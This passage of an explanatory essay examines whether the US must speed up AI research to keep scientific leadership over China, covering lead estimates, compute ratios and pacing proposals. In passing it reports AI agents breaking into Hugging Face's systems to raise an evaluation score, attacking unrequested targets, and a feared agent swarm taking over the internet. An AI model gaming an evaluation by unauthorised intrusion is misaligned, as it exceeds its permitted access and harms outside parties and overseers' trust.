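# Must the United States speed up AI research to avoid depending on China's models for science?

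## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Some Americans argue that the United States should speed up AI research to protect its scientific leadership. If it slows down, they say, a Chinese company will own the most capable AI model, American scientists will have to rent it, and important discoveries and scientific leadership will go to China. This argument is part of a wider case for outrunning China in AI, most of which is about military power. It dates back in part to 1945, when the engineer Vannevar Bush warned the US president against depending on other countries for basic science.

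### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's *weights*, a large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough *compute* (the computing power for training and running AI) can run the model. The *owner* is both the company that holds the weights and the state that has legal power over it. The owner of the Claude models, for example, is the American company Anthropic together with the US government.

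Most people who use a frontier model *rent* it, which means they send requests to a paid remote service while the owner keeps the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines.

A *lead* is the number of months the follower will take to match what the leader's best model can do now. *Scientific leadership* means a country's share of the most important discoveries and of the people who direct the work behind them. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities cheaply. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or models to foreigners or giving them access. *Pacing*, a word that became common in the summer of 2026, means deliberately running frontier AI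 research below its maximum speed while continuing to use AI.

### The seven premises

Many people argue that the United States must beat China in AI, and many argue that AI will transform science. Hardly anyone combines these claims into a full argument about American scientists paying to use a Chinese model. The list below is therefore a reconstruction from public statements, with each step put as strongly as its supporters could put it.

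1. *If the United States slows its AI research, China will own the best model.* Chinese labs are close behind and would keep going.
2. *That lead would last.* Better models help to build their successors, so whoever is ahead improves faster and the follower never closes the gap.
3. *Better models bring many more discoveries.* A country with the best model can run through hypotheses, experiments and analysis far faster than a country without it.
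4. *The discoveries go to the owner, and not to those who rent.* The owner can use its strongest model before anyone else has it, and decides who may rent it and on what terms.
5. *Models now matter more to scientific leadership than people, money and laboratories.* American universities and research budgets could not make up for the lack of the best model.
6. *Losing scientific leadership does grave harm*, whether to security, to prosperity or to the country's freedom to decide things for itself.
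7. *Speeding up prevents this at a cost worth paying.* The cost includes any extra danger that comes from building powerful systems in a hurry.

The steps depend on one another. Suppose China owns the best model for years and the model multiplies discoveries, but renters get as much out of it as the owner does. American scientists would then be like a laboratory that buys its microscopes abroad, and the argument would fail at premise 4. Or suppose the owner keeps the discoveries its model makes, but most important science still depends on skilled people and expensive equipment. China would gain something, but the United States could still lead. Someone could also accept premises 1 to 6 but reject premise 7, thinking that faster research is the wrong remedy because it would not preserve the lead or because something else would preserve it more safely.

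Much of the public debate is about a weaker conclusion, that the United States should not stop alone. This conclusion does not depend on most of the premises. Premise 7 is unnecessary, because a country that refuses to stop may continue at its present speed or more slowly. Premise 1 needs to hold only for a complete halt, and a country that halts while its rival keeps working will eventually fall behind. Premise 2 hardly matters, because the rival's lead lasts at least as long as the halt. Someone who fears Chinese drones or cyberattacks can also drop premises 3, 4 and 5 and replace the scientific harm in premise 6 with a military one. Someone who argues against stopping alone entirely on scientific grounds still needs premises 3, 4 and 5, but can weaken premise 5 to the claim that models matter a good deal.

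A third position, between "speed up" and "do not stop alone", is that the United States should slow down by no more than its lead over China allows. This position became important in September 2026.

### The pieces of the argument before September 2026

American talk of an AI race with China goes back to 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026. That year, China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, has defined winning as a world that runs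 on American technology instead of Chinese.

Karp's "own" and Sacks's "runs on" express two different ideas of victory, and the rental argument depends on both. It holds only if China has the best model and American scientists have no alternative to renting it.

Official American texts link AI, science and national power. In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), President Donald Trump wrote of "a new frontier of scientific discovery" and called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. On the plan's official page, the White House says America is in a race for global dominance in AI. In the White House press release (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning that race "non-negotiable" and said the plan would ensure that the world continued to run on American technology.

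Four months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme to use AI in scientific research, and the order's statement of purpose again begins from a race for technological dominance. Tech Policy Press quotes the order as aiming to "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery", strengthen national security and secure energy dominance, among other aims, and so further America's "global strategic leadership". The six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. In this sense, premise 3, that AI multiplies discoveries, and premise 6, that leadership in discovery is vital to the nation, are both government policy.

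The fullest version of the argument about science comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group near Washington, in Lin and Stewart's July 2026 newsletter article *Escape Velocity*. They describe the country's seventeen national laboratories, research universities, venture capital and open scientific culture as a "discovery engine" and a strategic asset. They argue that earlier technologies changed what people could build, whereas AI changes how fast people learn what to build. In their view, a nation that cuts the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and measurement from years to months wins the next technology and then the ones after it. They write that these gains eventually compound to "escape velocity", and that whoever reaches it first in AI-enabled discovery "will not be caught". Every month of delay, they argue, loses some of that advantage.

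This piece comes close to stating premises 2, 3 and 6 together. But Lin and Stewart want to speed up the use of AI for research. They ask for usable scientific data, better partnerships between laboratories and companies, and a single concrete goal for the Genesis Mission, and they name coordination as the main obstacle. They also say that America's true advantage lies in its institutional knowledge and not only in compute, which differs from premise 5. A government could follow all of this advice while frontier AI research went at a measured pace.

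Anthropic's version of the argument focuses on the models themselves. Its *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and shut down distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, compared with a lead that Anthropic estimated at "at least several months" at the time of writing. In the other, policymakers have let Chinese labs keep getting American chips and copying American models, and the two countries are nearly level.

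Several of the seven premises appear in the paper almost as listed. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and as AI does more of the research, this loop strengthens into "a durable lead in AI itself" (premise 2). Advanced models will shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI will extend to other critical technologies (premise 3). In the paper's favourable scenario, the world's best scientists keep moving to wherever the frontier is. This is related to premise 5, except that here the model attracts talent rather than replacing it.

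Anthropic also makes an argument about hacking that has the same form as premise 4. Its model Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company writes that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. Replacing software flaws with scientific discoveries would turn this into the rental argument, but Anthropic does not take that step. It makes recommendations about chips, distillation and the export of American AI, but does not call for American labs to go faster.

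Other writers make a commercial argument similar to the rental version. Lohn (2026), in April 2026 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treated being the world's technology supplier as a source of leverage. Cheap Chinese open-weight models now reduce the leverage the United States would otherwise have. Major American companies already use them, he added, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to a supplier. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, names two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or owning the ecosystem that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is ahead on the second and gaining "huge leverage" in the developing world.

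A scenario that the consultant Olaf Groth presented at an SCSP meeting in July is closer still, because it is about science. SCSP's *America’s Next Discovery Engine* describes the scenario as one in which the United States and China both have plenty of energy and use it to advance their own science, while every other country is reduced to an "order-taker". The rental argument differs by placing the United States among the order-takers.

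### The dispute over slowing down

The argument began to matter in practice when the heads of AI companies started talking about slowing down. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported his remarks and a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI researchers had signed. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly slow down, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. People who believe a pause would hand China an advantage apply the same reasoning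 to countries.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled agreement, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks, which is a defence of premise 7. By 14 September Trump was calling the executives' warnings a hoax. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, also dismissed the risks as overblown. Sacks suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and told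 them they didn't need anyone's permission to be careful.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, at first accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. On 15 September he went further, saying that the country could not have a moratorium without losing that edge and that the companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relays this from Reuters, along with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that AI labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted action to slow AI development.

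In June, Bessent was already calling China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In early October, he combined this view with a proposal for a joint warning system with China for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

The most developed case against slowing is Marc Thiessen's column *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), published in the Washington Post on 17 September. Thiessen compares AI with the nuclear arms race and argues that falling behind is more dangerous now. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more, but each generation of AI models helps to build the next. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who says a country can lose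 a lead in a way that is "never recoverable", since the leader's technology keeps improving faster than the follower's. This is the strongest form of premise 2. Thiessen and Brose are concerned with defeat in an arms race, and Trump, Johnson and Bessent likewise spoke of security and of winning in general. In September, supporters of speed relied mainly on the first two premises and the last two, and did not address the ones about science.

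The experts whom Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw less disagreement between the two camps than the Americans did. They said both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. One of them, Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans always assume that others will treat them as they would treat others, so they expect any country that gets ahead to push them down.

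### Amodei's position

Amodei is an awkward figure for both camps because he wants to slow down but also told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026) quotes the phrase with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for slowing. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outside evaluators confirm it, but he does not ask them to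 halt training. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies.

The essay also discusses China, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*. In it, Amodei agrees with Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided disaster they could dominate democracies militarily. He concludes that democracies may slow down only by the amount of their lead. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks what the lead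 is in, and points out that one country may be ahead in frontier models while another is ahead in scientific discovery, robotics or manufacturing.

Amodei accepts much of the argument for speed. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is a strong form of premise 3. He accepts premise 1 for any slowdown longer than the US lead, and he thinks the harm would be grave, although the harm he describes is military. But he rejects premise 7. He thinks the United States can protect its lead by denying China chips and stopping distillation, and can use the extra time to work on safety. He writes that coordinated pacing need not make the country lose its lead. He conceded to CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

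In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. He still wants safety talks with China, with export controls kept in place. The essay adds an outline for American legislation that includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a general duty to pace the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks America must slow down because of AI that builds better AI, which is the same reason Brose gives for why it must not.

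## If the United States slowed down, would China gain a lasting lead?

The effect of a slowdown depends on how large the American lead is and how fast China can work alone. In late 2026 American labs were probably between four and eleven months ahead of Chinese ones, and they had seven to ten times as much compute. If America stopped its AI research completely, China would take the lead within about two years. If America only slowed down, China might catch up but would struggle to take and keep the lead.

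### The size of the lead

The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs. The longest record of this gap comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). American companies have built every model that has topped the ECI since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

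In July 2026 many people concluded that China had closed the gap with American AI. On the 16th the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which cautioned that newer American models might soon regain some of that lead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K3* (2026), rated the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its general index. On a test of office work, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*, argued that nothing in the technology keeps competitors out, so the race will end in a tie.

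Two other pieces of evidence support him. The data site *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index 2026, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. In October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

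Kimi K3 compared less well with American models on harder tests. When the British and American governments' AI institutes tested it on hacking tasks, it scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The official account, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a benchmark that requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 also did worse on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, than GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older.

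That last result comes from a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, who explains much of the disagreement. People use "the gap" for two different things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese labs will take to match the best American model of today, which for this analysis was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April. The answer also depends on the index:

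| Index | Backward-looking, from the nearest American models | Backward-looking, from trend lines | Forward-looking, from trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months | not estimated |
| ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months | 8.6 (Moonshot alone), 8.8 (Z.ai alone) or 11 (all Chinese labs together) |

More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of tests of AI agents and short coding problems, which are public and easy to train for. The index also doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. The ECI does, using a method from exam design called item response theory. This method assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. A good score on a hard test therefore counts for more. Scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a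 measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability.

The argument about slowing down depends on the forward-looking gap, which estimates how much time a country has. It is also the less certain of the two gaps, because it is a forecast. Both kinds of estimate leave out models that companies haven't announced. For example, Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. Scaling01 adds that American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of their lead.

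In hacking, the gap has narrowed since 2025. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in July 2026. On three new tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

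Chinese models are therefore nearly as good as American ones for much everyday work, and Chinese labs can close a particular gap within weeks. On the hardest tasks, including those closest to scientific research, they were still several months behind. The calculations below use a lag of 7.5 months, the middle of Wang's range.

### The compute advantage

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates nine times. In December 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the ratio between the two countries' top five labs at about 10 to 1. An older count by Epoch AI, which *US vs China* reproduces, found the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in American computing clusters and 110,000 in Chinese ones in March 2025, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1.

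These estimates differ partly because they count different things. A comparison of whole countries includes chips that aren't used for frontier models, while a comparison of labs leaves them out. Epoch's count covered only 10 to 20% of the world's clusters. Chinese labs also rent chips abroad and smuggle others in, and nobody has a reliable total for those. The dates of the estimates also matter if, as Wang believes, the American advantage is still growing.

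Ratios between individual companies vary much more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. The gap is smaller for giants such as Alibaba, but according to Brookings, Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

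China is only months behind the United States despite having a ninth of the compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, explains that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A lab with few chips can put most of them into one good model, but it then has less left for experiments and for serving customers.

How a country divides its chips also matters. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed a fivefold American advantage in compute but expected a lead of only three to six months. On this view, the quality of the best model depends on how much compute a single project can use. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced chips, while OpenAI had 5 to 10% and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had barely 1%.

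### How long would the lead last?

A simple calculation can illustrate the time involved, though it is not a forecast. It measures progress in months of full-speed American research and assumes that China has been keeping pace, a constant L months behind. The United States then slows to a fraction p of its full speed. The share s of Chinese progress that depends on American work slows in the same proportion.

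Each month, the United States now advances by p and China by (1−s) + sp. China gains the difference, which works out as (1−s)(1−p). The lead therefore vanishes after

L / ((1−s)(1−p)) months.

With a lead of 7.5 months, the results are:

| American pace | China does not depend on American work (s = 0) | Half of Chinese progress depends on it (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt (p = 0) | 7.5 months | 15 months |
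| Half speed (p = 0.5) | 15 months | 30 months |
| Three-quarters speed (p = 0.75) | 30 months | 60 months |

How long the United States would stay ahead depends heavily on its starting lead. If it slowed to half speed and s = 0, a four-month lead would last eight months and an eleven-month lead would last twenty-two.

The share s matters just as much, and estimates of the lead in months don't measure it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December 2026) argue that people who want to pace AI should ask what the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese abilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data and those that come from the United States. The American part includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, returning researchers and the use of American models to do research. Not all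 of this would stop in a slowdown, since smuggled chips, for example, would work just as well.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies' dependence on American AI is a reason for the United States to slow down even without a treaty. If it did, those companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

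The formula assumes that China is only keeping pace and that the share s stays constant, and both assumptions could be wrong. China may be catching up, since scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 even without a slowdown, though on the ECI they never do. The share s is also likely to change. As Chinese models approach the best American ones, Chinese labs have less to copy and must make more of the advances themselves, so their progress would depend increasingly on their own compute.

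### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

Parrack (2026) makes the fullest argument from compute in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, which Forethought published in October. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only whether it would endanger the United States. Parrack concludes that the risk looks acceptable, because the main American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, which the country would keep while pacing.

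More compute speeds up research by letting a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at the same time. The gain is less than proportional because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack assumes that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. In this estimate, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

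If the same rule holds when a lab cuts back, a lab with half its research compute would still work at about 70% of full speed, and one with a quarter would work at half speed. An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research compute with less than a third of its own. Parrack suggests that it could instead use twice as much as the Chinese lab, which would make it about 1.4 times as fast, and use the rest for safety and security.

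Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. With equally good models, the United States could still put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. If China used half its compute for research and America matched that amount, the American advantage in what remained would be about 17 to 1. (Call China's compute 1 and America's 9. Each spends 0.5, which leaves 0.5 and 8.5.)

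Parrack also doubts that working at full speed produces the fastest progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks.

The exponent is the least certain number in this argument, because it is a rough estimate and nobody has measured it well. But the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. The American lab would be about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese one with an exponent of 0.3, and about 2.4 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7.

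If the United States works 1.9 times as fast as China, it should be pulling away, but it hasn't been. One explanation is that Chinese labs make up the difference by learning from American work. In that case, as a rough estimate, their own research runs at about 53% of the American speed (1 divided by 1.9), and the other 47% of their progress depends on the United States. If America slowed to, say, 60% of full speed, China would gain ground for a while and then run out of things to copy. Its own research would still be slower than America's, so it would never take the lead. The other explanation is that Chinese labs use their compute better than the square-root rule implies. If so, s could be near zero, and the United States at half speed would lose its lead in 15 months.

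In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move most of their compute from improving AI to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) by about a year. By the square-root rule, the cut would leave such a company progressing at roughly half speed. Ordinary safety rules would slow companies far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold compute advantage and estimates that the rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by 1 or 2%.

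Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not, which could create a national project far larger than any present Chinese lab. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips into one effort, giving it at least as much compute as OpenAI. Parrack's figures favour America more, partly because the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute is now higher. On those figures, each American frontier lab could match half of China's total compute with a small fraction of its own. Pooling would also require China to take chips from fiercely competing companies and their customers.

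Export controls might also fail during an American slowdown, which would be serious because the whole case rests on the compute ratio. If a leading American lab's compute advantage fell from 3.5 times to 2 times, its advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, and at equal compute it would disappear. There are some signs that the controls are under strain. Axios reported extensive smuggling of Nvidia chips, and the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul (2026) notes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. But failing controls would weaken the American position at any speed, and the United States could speed up again when it noticed the failure. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

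The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident. Parrack's point about the number of AI workers partly answers this, because a country with nine times the compute can do more even if its model is slightly worse. Brose asks whether the United States could then regain its lead.

### Can a country recover a lost lead?

Recursive self-improvement alone does not imply Brose's claim that a lost lead may never be recovered. If both countries follow the same path of growth and one is eight months behind, its lag stays at eight months. When the follower builds a model as good as the leader's present one, that model will help its research as much as it helped the leader's, so the follower will then make the same progress the leader made.

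The gap in ability grows even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can do doubles about every four months. If the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, a follower's model eight months behind can do 4-hour tasks. A year later, the leader's model can do 128-hour tasks and the follower's can do 32-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from 12 hours to 96. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two months, the same eight-month lag would mean that the leader's model could do tasks 16 times as long as the follower's could.

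Brose is right that being behind can become more dangerous as AI speeds up. If progress is fast enough, an eight-month lead could give one country a decisive weapon that the other lacks. But a lead becomes permanent only if the leader advances faster than the follower or stops the follower from advancing.

Greater compute would let a country pull steadily ahead. If two countries start level and one works 1.9 times as fast, the slower one is almost eleven months behind after a year, and the gap keeps growing. At present, the United States is better placed than China to build such a lead. If China got three months ahead because the United States had slowed down, then on Parrack's figures the United States could return to full speed and catch up in a little over three months. It would take longer in practice, because China's better model would speed up Chinese research in the meantime. If that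 boost were large enough, China could stay ahead despite having less compute, and Brose would be right. For that to happen, a few months of extra progress would have to be worth more than a compute advantage of 3.5 to 1.

American labs have been ahead since 2023, with better models and more chips, but Chinese labs have stayed within four to fourteen months of them. This suggests that a lead doesn't necessarily keep growing, but it is only weak evidence about the future because AI has only recently begun to do a large share of AI research.

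Revenue can also help a company keep its lead, because the leading company earns more and can buy more chips and hire better people. Wang describes this happening in the United States, where labs use their revenue to attract researchers from around the world, including China. A Chinese company with the best model might eventually do the same.

China would be most likely to gain a lasting lead if it fixed its chip shortage during an American slowdown. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, and has 39 nuclear power plants under construction. Wang writes that if China had enough chips, it would have almost every other advantage, including more researchers. He used to expect China to win in the long run for this reason, but changed his mind during the past year because the compute gap kept widening, Beijing restricted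 Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips, and entrepreneurs had reason to fear the state. A slowdown of a year or two looks much safer than one of ten years, because China's chip shortage may be over within a decade.

The other way to make a lead permanent is to block the follower. The United States already does this to some extent through export controls. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that it should be ready to threaten to restrict trade with China further to get a deal on pacing. China has no equivalent power over America's supply of Nvidia chips. A Chinese lab with a much stronger model might find other means, such as cyberattacks on American data centres, and could use them for as long as it stayed ahead.

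### Has self-improvement already begun?

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on pretraining that seemed to show the path becoming much steeper. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure the result by *loss*, roughly how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

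In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, which evaluates frontier models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

If Chinese labs made the same gains with the same delay, they would still be 7.5 months behind, but the difference in loss would be seven times as large. If they did not find the same improvements and continued at the old rate, they would need more than four years to cover what OpenAI now covers in 7.5 months. These illustrative calculations show that a lead can stay short in months while the gap in loss widens, and that it can lengthen suddenly if the leader makes discoveries and keeps them secret. On this reading, the United States would begin a slowdown in late 2026 from a stronger position than the July estimates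 suggest, but faster progress would also mean that China gained more if it took the lead.

One curve is not strong evidence of a lasting trend. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model released around the time the curve bent as two years of research arriving at once. The company may have been working through a backlog, and such a burst of progress would not continue indefinitely.

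Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, makes this point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the size of the omission with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Chinese labs could therefore narrow the gap through reinforcement learning even while falling behind in pretraining.

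The general capability indices do not show the same bend. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that differences in how well models use long outputs might explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the mismatch, the sevenfold figure is better evidence about OpenAI's pretraining than about the gap between America and China.

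Evidence that AI itself caused the recent progress is also incomplete. In September, Denain said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that the labs had not published strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had been doubling every month. METR has since examined internal evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

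Anthropic's models started improving about twice as fast in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Reasoning models had just arrived, and Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later. If so, the late-2025 acceleration was a one-time gain from a new technique that rivals can adopt, rather than the kind of gain Brose's spiral requires, which keeps producing further gains.

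### Is China trying to get there first?

Premise 1 assumes that Chinese labs would keep advancing to the frontier and beyond. Several observers think China has other priorities. Gul writes that American companies make "moonshot attempts" at artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, while China cares more about practical uses and spreading AI through its economy. *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* (Wu, 2026) describes a strategy of making models cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption, which reduces American profits without competing at the frontier. Wang says Beijing has explicitly focused on manufacturing and avoided Silicon Valley's talk of machines that replace everyone.

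Other evidence suggests that some Chinese labs want to be first, or at least would take the lead if they had the chance. A company content with cheap, adequate models would have had little reason to build Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs more to run than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' office test. Some Chinese researchers aim at general intelligence but expect to reach it by combining AI models with robots. Salib argues that China will not sign any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. The State Council's goal was for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay several months behind.

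Chinese companies can also be more ambitious than their government. Gul counts dozens of Chinese firms that build competitive models, including a phone maker, a food-delivery company and a firm that grew out of a hedge fund's side project. If one gives up, others remain. Gul suspects that no single Chinese company will beat the top American labs at everything, and that different ones will lead in different fields, as TikTok's owner ByteDance already does in video. In that case, American scientists would have many competing Chinese suppliers, some of which publish their models' weights, rather than the single owner assumed in the rental argument.

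If the United States slowed down moderately, China's intentions would matter most once China had caught up. Until then, Chinese labs can use methods that others have shown to work, and the chance to sell cheap models is reason enough to do so. To pull ahead, they would have to find new methods through their own trial and error, with far fewer chips than American labs have. A Chinese government that wanted to be first might pool the country's compute for this research, but one that wanted better factories might not think it worth the expense.

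## How much does a better model add to scientific discovery?

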